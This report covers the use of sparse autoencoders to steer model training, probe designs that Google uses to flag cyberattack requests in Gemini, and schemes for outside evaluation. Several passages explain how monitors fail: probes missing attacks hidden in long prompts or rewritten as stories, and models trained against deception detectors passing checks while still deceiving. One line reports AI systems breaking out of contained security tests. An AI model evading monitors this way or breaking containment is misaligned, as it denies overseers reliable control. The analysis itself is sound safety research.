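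On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of answers that slipped into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. A baseline method with a different penalty reduced it to 0.53%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, compared with 0.70% for the baseline.

The Qwen Team says the method maintains or slightly improves the models' other abilities, but its results are mixed. On the larger model, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 95.9 to 98.3, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 52.2 to 50.1.

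The same kind of penalty could improve safety or ordinary performance, because the calculation is the same whatever the latent represents. A safety team might use it to suppress a latent linked to deceiving users, while a product team might suppress one linked to a misleading correlation, such as the question marks that happened to separate harmless from harmful prompts in Google DeepMind's data. A model that doesn't rely on such correlations should do better on unfamiliar examples, which customers would notice.

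Keeping a model from learning a behavior this way requires a latent that is specific enough to that behavior. The Qwen Team also wanted to stop models from getting stuck in endless repetition, and found latents that cause it. But the same latents are active when a model repeats a question at the user's request, so suppressing them could have damaged that ability. The team dropped the penalty and tried another method.

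### Choosing what a model learns from

Latents can also help developers pick training examples. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses them to find a varied set of instructions for fine-tuning. *FineScope* (2025) uses them to select examples on one subject from a large unlabelled collection, then trains a smaller, specialised model on those examples.

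Two texts can look different but teach a model the same thing. *Qwen-Scope* gives an example from two well-known sets of mathematics problems. One problem is to find what percentage of a woman's spools of thread are blue, and the other is to find what percentage of a woman's socks are red. If the same latents are active on both problems, a developer may need only one of the problems.

Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, built a complete training schedule on this idea. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Their pool contained about 103,000 mathematics problems, and they arranged it in three stages:

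1. They worked out how training on each problem would change a small model, and expressed that change in terms of the SAE's directions. When two problems would have much the same effect, they dropped the one with the weaker effect. They also kept all the problems that the small model always failed.
2. They sorted the remaining problems into ten groups according to which latents were active, and ordered each group from easy to hard. A simple formula predicted the difficulty from the latents and from basic facts such as length, after training on 3,000 labelled problems.
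3. They filled each batch mostly from one group, with a few problems swapped in from others.

With this schedule and about 43% of the data, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 52.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 49.5% after ordinary training on all the data. It also reached a set level of accuracy in 42% fewer steps on average, which is a capability gain too because training needs less computation. Running the whole pool through the SAE took about an hour on one graphics card, but training the SAEs and having the small model attempt the problems required further computation.

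Alibaba's team used latents to guide the writing of new training examples instead of selecting existing ones. They looked for safety-related latents that none of their training examples activated, had a language model write prompts and answers to match the latents' descriptions, and kept the examples that activated those latents. Adding 4,000 such examples to 4,000 real ones gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72% for 4,000 synthetic examples written without the latents. Training on 120,000 real examples did only slightly better, at 78.75%.

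The accuracy figure behind this apparently large saving combines two kinds of error. Compared with 8,000 real examples, the mixed set cut wrong refusals of harmless requests from 34.5% to 20.5%, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. So the latents mainly made the model more helpful. That is a useful gain, but it also shows how easily a method presented as safety work can turn out to be a way to improve the product.

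### Rewarding the right words

In the reinforcement learning that Jing and colleagues used, called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares them:

A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is the reward for one attempt. If two attempts out of four are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each right attempt gets a value A of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training applies that value to every token in the attempt, so the decisive step in a right answer gets the same credit as a minor word like "we".

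Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, used an SAE to share out the credit. For each token, they compared the active latents with those in the other attempts at the same problem. The token's score is:

S = ρ(s⁺ − s⁻)

s⁺ and s⁻ are the token's average similarity to the right and the wrong attempts. The factor ρ is 1 when half the attempts are right, and shrinks as the split becomes less even. Zhao and colleagues put the scores on a common scale, multiplied them by a constant α, and added the result to A. If α is 1 and a token's scaled score is 1.5, the token's total is 2.5 in a right attempt and 0.5 in a wrong one, so training encourages the model to keep a useful step even from a failed attempt.

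On geometry problems, the highest-scoring latents were for words such as "spherical" and "volume", while the lowest-scoring were for punctuation and words such as "if" and "to".

To check whether the scores follow correct reasoning, the researchers had a language model make small edits to the attempts. Edits that introduced a mistake, such as changing 8 × 3 = 24 to 8 × 3 = 25, lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average. Edits that corrected a mistake raised it by only 0.16.

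The Qwen Team's experience suggests that latents are more useful for teaching a model what to avoid than for producing good answers. The team first tried to steer a model towards better solutions and have it learn from them. This failed because steering couldn't produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps, and it risked making the text less natural. The team then used the repetition latents to make one attempt in each group bad on purpose. The model received a low reward for that attempt and learned to avoid endless repetition much faster than with ordinary training.

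### How much of the gain comes from the SAE?

An SAE method should be compared with the best alternative that doesn't need an SAE, not only with ordinary training. The table shows average percentage scores on six mathematics tests. The two studies used different sets of tests, so scores aren't comparable between studies.

| Study and model | Ordinary GRPO | Best alternative without an SAE | With an SAE |
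|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49.5 | 50.6 | 52.6 |
| Jing and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.0 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 35.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | 35.3 | 38.8 | 41.9 |

The SAE methods did best every time, but their lead over the next-best method was usually smaller than their lead over ordinary training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordering the problems by their supplied difficulty labels gave about a third of the SAE method's improvement over ordinary training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, ordering them using the model's raw activations gave about three-quarters of the improvement, half a point less than the SAE method.

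The largest gain in the table, 6.6 points on OLMo-3-7B, can also be roughly matched by changing the training algorithm instead of adding an SAE. Zhao and colleagues ran the same experiments with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that measures changes over a whole answer instead of token by token. GSPO without an SAE scored 41.7 on that model, almost the same as GRPO with one. Adding the SAE to GSPO raised the score by another 1.4 points.

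Zhao and colleagues also repeated their method on Qwen3-1.7B with raw activations in place of latents, which is the most direct check of whether the SAE matters. Raw activations averaged 36.5 across six tests, and latents averaged 38.7. Most of this difference comes from AMC, a set of competition problems on which raw activations scored 26.5 and latents 34.9. These scores fit a test of 83 questions, which would make the difference seven questions. Without AMC, the gap between the averages shrinks to 0.9 points, and raw activations scored higher than latents on two of the other five tests.

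*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained an SAE on pieces of reasoning that had earned high or low rewards. Its latents seemed to separate the two kinds well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they separate cleanly. An SAE trained without the rewards scored 0.01. The researchers then found that the first SAE's latents mostly tracked whether a solution looked complete.

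A developer who rewarded such latents might get solutions that look finished rather than correct ones. The result shows that a convincing pattern in the latents can have a trivial explanation. It doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues, who didn't build their SAE from sorted rewards and whose edits changed only one step of the solution.

### Would it work on a leading model?

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest Gemma model with official SAEs has 27 billion. Models of these sizes have a lot of room to improve. On AIME 2025, the models that Zhao and colleagues trained scored between 0 and 10%, which is at most three of the 30 questions. A method that raises a model's score from one right answer to two may not help the largest Gemma 4 model, which answered most of the AIME 2026 questions correctly.

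The gains also tended to be smaller on larger models from the same family. In Jing and colleagues' experiments, the improvement over ordinary training was 3.1 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.9 on the 7-billion-parameter one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with GRPO, it was 3.1 points on the smaller Qwen3 model and 1.5 on the larger. The Qwen Team's penalty removed nearly three-quarters of the slips into Chinese on the smaller model, but less than a third on the larger one. Two sizes per study aren't enough to establish a trend, and larger models start from higher scores, which leaves less room to improve.

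No company that sells interpretability tools reported any of these gains. Zhao, Jing and their colleagues work at universities. The Qwen Team gives its SAEs away, but it ran its own tests and has an interest in showing that its models and tools are useful. Companies with closed models may have found larger gains and kept them private, since they would want to hide a cheaper way to train from their competitors.

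### What would Gemma Scope add?

A rival wouldn't need Gemma Scope to use any of these methods. Jing and colleagues trained their own SAEs, and Zhao and colleagues used a different design, BatchTopK. Training the SAEs in *Diversity-driven Data Selection* took no more than 32 high-end graphics cards, which is very few for a company that trains its own large models.

Gemma Scope makes more difference to researchers with small budgets, and some of them want to improve models. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) applies an SAE from the first suite to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, to try to improve its reasoning in languages with little training text by using features from languages with plenty. Each experiment ran on a single graphics card. Any success with Gemma would help a rival only if the method also worked on the rival's model.

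The SAEs themselves, and not just the published methods, could be useful to a company with a closed model. A rival could run its own training data through Gemma, sort the data with Gemma Scope, and train its closed model on the result. The SAE only sorts the training problems, so it doesn't use the activations of the model that learns from them. Jing and colleagues took their latents from models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the resulting schedule still improved a model with 7 billion. It is uncertain whether a rival's model would also improve, because all the models in their main experiments came from the Qwen family.

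The tools would probably benefit a rival only slightly. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the latents beat the best alternative by half a point. A rival could also get the same kind of information from a small model of its own.

### Misuse

Anyone with an open model's weights can already remove its safeguards by training it further, without these tools. The tools might help people better understand why a safeguard fails. Google DeepMind lists finding new jailbreaks as an intended use of the second suite, along with detecting and fixing them.

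Hobbhahn and Chan describe a different problem, which could occur without any bad intent. If researchers publish good tools for detecting deception, developers may train their models against those tools. The models would then pass the known checks while still deceiving people in ways the checks don't cover. Nanda similarly worried that using interpretability to guide training might break the techniques and make failures harder to see.

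The methods in this section carry some of that risk because they use latents in the training signal. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the SAE stayed fixed while the model changed. A model trained this way could, in principle, learn to activate the rewarded latents without doing the reasoning they were supposed to indicate. If a company used the same latents for training and monitoring, its monitoring could therefore become less reliable even as the model's score improved.

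## What other ways of sharing exist, and what would each disclose?

Because Google DeepMind's tools work only on Gemma, outsiders can't use them to check what Google claims about Gemini. For instance, Google says it guards Gemini against misuse with probes that read the model's activations. A researcher can build a similar probe for Gemma and count the attacks it misses, but that count won't show how many attacks Gemini's probes miss. The researcher can't measure that directly without Gemini's activations.

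Outsiders can still test Gemini by sending it prompts. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators usually work this way, giving a system questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR it is hard to be sure that such results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. An evaluator who could also read activations might notice, for example, that a model had recognised a test and was adjusting its behaviour.

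A complete suite for Gemini would be one remedy, but companies have tried or promised several others that reveal less.

### Findings without the tools

Anthropic publishes detailed studies of its Claude models but, unlike Google DeepMind with Gemma, does not release the models' weights or the tools it trained on them.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph showed latents for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step toward the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

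Readers learn something specific here about a model that people use, which no study of Gemma can offer. But Anthropic chose the prompt, ran the experiment and decided to publish the result. No one outside the company can repeat the experiment with fifty other cities to see how often the explanation holds.

Outsiders can check the circuit tracing method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a code library that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Members of an Anthropic fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia hosts a website for exploring the graphs. Since version 0.3.1 of the library, Neuronpedia can also trace circuits in Gemma 3.

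A researcher could repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma. Success would suggest that the method finds real steps in more than one model, though it wouldn't confirm what happened inside Claude. Anthropic also acknowledges that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

Anthropic reveals little about Claude by publishing graphs, since a graph needn't include any weights or even the model's width. It does disclose the method, which Google DeepMind later used when testing its own multi-layer tools. To trace a circuit, outsiders need code for drawing graphs, a set of transcoders, and a model they can run. Anthropic has supplied the code, and Google the transcoders and the model, so outsiders can now trace circuits in Gemma, though neither company lets them do so in its flagship model.

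### Tools for an older model

OpenAI was more cautious in 2024 with its SAE research on GPT-4. It published its training code, along with finished SAEs for GPT-2 Small, whose weights had been public since 2019. It did not release the GPT-4 SAEs, but it published a website with examples of text that activated some of their latents.

Outsiders can use the GPT-2 SAEs to check whether OpenAI's training method works as described. They can only read the examples for GPT-4 and Anthropic's account of Claude.

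The model's age also limits what researchers can study. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, roughly a seventieth as many as Gemma 2 9B. OpenAI never trained it to hold a conversation or refuse harmful requests, so researchers can't use it to study refusals or jailbreaks, which are among the main purposes of Gemma Scope 2. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing new about its models by releasing these SAEs, and the release did similarly little to help outsiders with safety research.

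A company could release a more recent model. If Google released the weights of a retired Gemini model along with SAEs for it, outsiders could examine a system that many people had relied on. They could also test how closely Gemma's features match that Gemini model's. Google would disclose much more than OpenAI did, because the old weights might reveal design choices that Google still uses.

### A method without the model

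Google DeepMind has published one detailed account of work on Gemini's activations, as a recipe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the cheaper Gemini models, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

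A probe of this kind scores each token and then combines the scores into one for the whole prompt. A simple linear probe averages them. Suppose someone hides a 20-token request for an attack among 900,000 tokens of harmless code, and the tokens in the request score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is almost exactly −1, so a probe that flags anything above 0 will miss the attack. Using the highest score would catch it, but a single token scoring 5 in harmless code would then set off a false alarm.

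The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages the scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average:

score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is a weight that depends on the token's activation, and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t. If the weights are equal, one stray token among nine ordinary ones gives an average of −0.4, which doesn't trigger the alarm. The 20-token request fills a whole window, so its highest average is 5.

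The team trained most of its probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones:

| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

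The selected probe had a slightly higher overall error (2.64%) than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it judged every prompt (2.04%), but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending only the roughly 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

The overall error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The plain linear probe scored 6.18% on this measure despite missing nearly every long attack. That weighting makes sense for a product that receives almost entirely harmless requests, but a regulator might prefer a different one, so it helps that the researchers also published the separate error rates. These include some unflattering results, such as the selected probe's 42% miss rate on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

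They also published the formulas, the training settings and the number of examples in each dataset. They did not release the instructions they gave the attacking model, and the tests used private material, including real users' prompts with personal details removed. They say the activations come from the layer halfway through the model, but don't give that layer's number or the length of its activations. The paper therefore doesn't disclose Gemini's depth or width, and an SAE suite would have revealed both.

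To let others build on the work, the team tested the probe designs on Gemma 2 9B with public datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study. The best beat logistic regression by about three points of AUC. But these tests used ordinary short texts, and the probe that took a weighted average over the whole text did as well as any. On Gemini, the same kind of probe missed most long attacks. Someone who repeated only the public experiments would therefore miss the most important difference between the designs, which is how well they work on long texts.

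Outsiders can use the paper to check that the designs work, but they can't verify the error rates Google reports for Gemini. Google also gave rivals a useful method, evidently on purpose, since it presents the paper as a case study for other developers. Training a probe directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and a rival can avoid most of that cost by adopting the ten-token design. Attackers may also learn, for instance, that a harmful request is harder to detect inside a story. But they can discover this by trial and error, and the paper doesn't specify exactly which probe Google runs.

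### Letting outsiders test a closed model

A company can also let vetted outsiders examine a closed model without giving them a copy. The outsiders send in experiments or come to the company's offices.

An evaluator could check a claim about Gemini's probes in four steps:

1. The evaluator writes new attacks and harmless prompts, with a label for each.
2. Google runs the prompts through Gemini and records whether the probe flags them.
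3. Google sends back the probe's verdicts but no activations.
4. The evaluator compares the verdicts with the labels and publishes the error rates.

The evaluator learns how well the probe works and nothing about Gemini's width, depth or weights. But Google sees the prompts in the second step and could tune the probe to them before the next test. The evaluator also has to trust that Google used the same model and probe that its customers get.

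Sealed computing environments could address the first problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmarks of proprietary models more trustworthy. In a double-blind evaluation, the testers never receive the model and the developer never sees the questions. An SAE or probe could similarly run on a model's activations inside the sealed environment, with only an agreed result released.

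Cryptography can help with the second problem as well. A company can publish a digital fingerprint of a model's weights. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but it changes if anyone alters them, so an evaluator can confirm that two tests used the same model. To confirm that customers get that model too, someone would have to inspect the servers that handle their requests.

The more freedom evaluators have, the more they learn about the model's design. Suppose they can submit any direction and receive its exact score on an activation. In the two-number example from earlier, the direction (1, 0) would return 1.8 and (0, 1) would return 2.4, which together make up the whole activation. For a model with a width of 5,000, they would need 5,000 requests to recover an activation. A company could prevent this by limiting the number of requests, rounding the scores, or training the probes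 itself on examples that the evaluators supply.

These limits suit testing a specific claim that both sides can define beforehand better than they suit an open-ended search. An evaluator looking for signs of a hidden goal may need to follow up on unexpected results, try different layers and change activations, and can't list every experiment in advance. This requires access closer to what the company's own researchers have.

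### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Both companies' AI systems had broken into outside organisations during security tests that were supposed to be contained.

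Anthropic says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. That could include reading activations or using Anthropic's private SAEs, but neither company appears to have explicitly promised this. Employees' access varies, since someone who works on a product may have no reason to see a model's internals. Anthropic has said it is still working out the details.

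Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who does other significant business with the laboratory. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

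Google doesn't appear to have made the same pledge. On 12 September, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. In the same post he mentioned Google's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Río Negro's *Google respaldó una pausa en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the body as a public-private organisation modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, with 30-day safety audits before release.

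Google signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. NPR reports that the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Google could keep that promise by having an outsider review its procedures, without giving anyone access to Gemini's activations.

The next day, Google said it would voluntarily give the US government access to its newest model before the public gets it, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur (*Prepameten model umetne inteligence*). A government can do a lot of testing with prompts alone, so early access needn't include the model's internals either.

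### Who decides what becomes public

People outside the company benefit from embedded evaluators only if the evaluators can report what they find. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies feared that the evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

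Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over full reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

The companies have also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at another laboratory at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to compare models from different companies.

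Reuters adds that information a laboratory regards as intellectual property can also be information people need to judge a model's risk. This overlap is especially likely in interpretability. Suppose evaluators found that a monitor missed attacks because it read the wrong layer. A full report would explain which layer it read and where the missing information was, which are both details of the model's design. Without those details, the report might say only that the monitor had a weakness, and other researchers couldn't assess the evaluators' explanation.

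Staff may also hesitate to speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that and says it is completing contracts with outside assessors.

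Sealed testing seems to offer the best trade-off for checking a precise claim, such as how many attacks a probe misses, because it produces evidence about the closed model and reveals little else. Embedded evaluators are better able to find problems that no one has thought to test for, provided they can see the model's internals and publish enough to be believed.

| Way of sharing | What outsiders can check | What the developer discloses |
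|---|---|---|
| Tools for an open-weight model (Gemma Scope) | Claims about Gemma | How it builds the tools, and the open model itself |
| Findings without tools (Anthropic on Claude) | Whether the method works on open-weight models | The method and selected facts about the closed model |
| Tools for an older model (OpenAI on GPT-2) | Whether the training method works on that model | The method, and almost nothing about current models |
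| A method without the model (probes for Gemini) | Whether the method works on open-weight models | The method, its error rates and some weaknesses |
| Sealed testing | Agreed claims about the closed model | Test results, and little about design if the outputs are limited |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly most claims, but the public has to rely on the evaluators' account | Possibly a great deal to the evaluators, and an unsettled amount to the public |
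| Tools for a closed model, without its weights | Almost nothing | Width, depth and perhaps an approximation of large parts of the model |

### Could rival states work on these tools together?

Companies worry about losing an advantage to each other, and governments worry about losing one to rival states. The United States and China both have leading AI developers, and a serious accident in one country could harm the other. Each has reason to want the other's systems to be safe, but also to avoid helping it build more powerful ones.

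Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors.

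Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways that cooperation on safety could backfire. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They rate four areas of research on each risk:

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
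|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure for safety research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

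They conclude that verification and protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation, but they don't rule out the other two areas. They don't rate interpretability. The closest area they do rate is infrastructure, which includes software for safety research. One of their examples is NNsight, a package for studying the internals of open-weight models.

Tools for open-weight models would probably do better on most of these criteria than infrastructure in general. Infrastructure is rated moderate for exposing secrets because a joint project might build on a country's existing systems, and moderate for harm partly because someone could misuse shared computing power. Two research groups that train SAEs on Gemma or Qwen can each use their own computers, public text and a model that anyone can already download.

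Such work also would not obviously favour one side, because teams at Alibaba and Fudan University have already built their own suites and the main American methods are in published papers. The effect on capabilities is harder to rate. Researchers have used SAEs to improve small models slightly, so "minimal to moderate" seems right for now.

Sensitive information could still leak in two ways. First, researchers looking for latents related to designing biological weapons would need expert examples of the knowledge that governments want to contain. They could avoid this by choosing other subjects, such as hallucination or sycophancy. Second, researchers from companies with closed models might accidentally reveal what they know from private work, for instance by advising a partner against an approach because it had failed on Gemini.

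Tampering is the hardest risk to handle. One side could supply an SAE that lacks a latent for some hidden behaviour in a model. With open weights, the other side could train its own SAE and compare the two, but a missing latent wouldn't prove tampering, because SAEs trained on the same model differ anyway. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing everything in public and paying people to find flaws, which would work here too. If both sides published their training code and data, each could repeat the other's run and look for unexplained differences.

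Precedent is part of the case for cooperating. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Similarly, researchers can demonstrate interpretability methods on Gemma without mentioning Gemini.

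Joint work could also prepare for inspections. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Two states might likewise agree on a probe or SAE design, test it together on open-weight models, and later use it in sealed tests of closed models. Each side would be more likely to trust a tool it had helped develop.

To allow this kind of inspection, the owner of a closed model would have to train a new SAE for it, and the inspectors would have to trust that training. A state that knew exactly how the inspection worked could also train its model to pass. Nuclear inspectors can rely on the physics of radioactive material, but no one has yet shown that an SAE reliably finds a model's true concepts.

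The other main objection is that the work may be safe to share only because it doesn't yet accomplish much. If it becomes more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety, as Hobbhahn and Chan suspect, tools good enough to reassure a rival government would also be worth withholding from that government. A low rating based on today's SAEs would then need revision just as cooperation became valuable.

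For now, SAEs and transcoders for open-weight models seem, on balance, a fairly safe subject for American and Chinese researchers, if they work in public and avoid weapons-related topics. Neither government would lose much, since both already have access to most of the knowledge. But neither should expect the work to reassure it about the other country's most capable closed models. That would require some form of supervised access, which companies in both countries have yet to settle even with evaluators they chose themselves.
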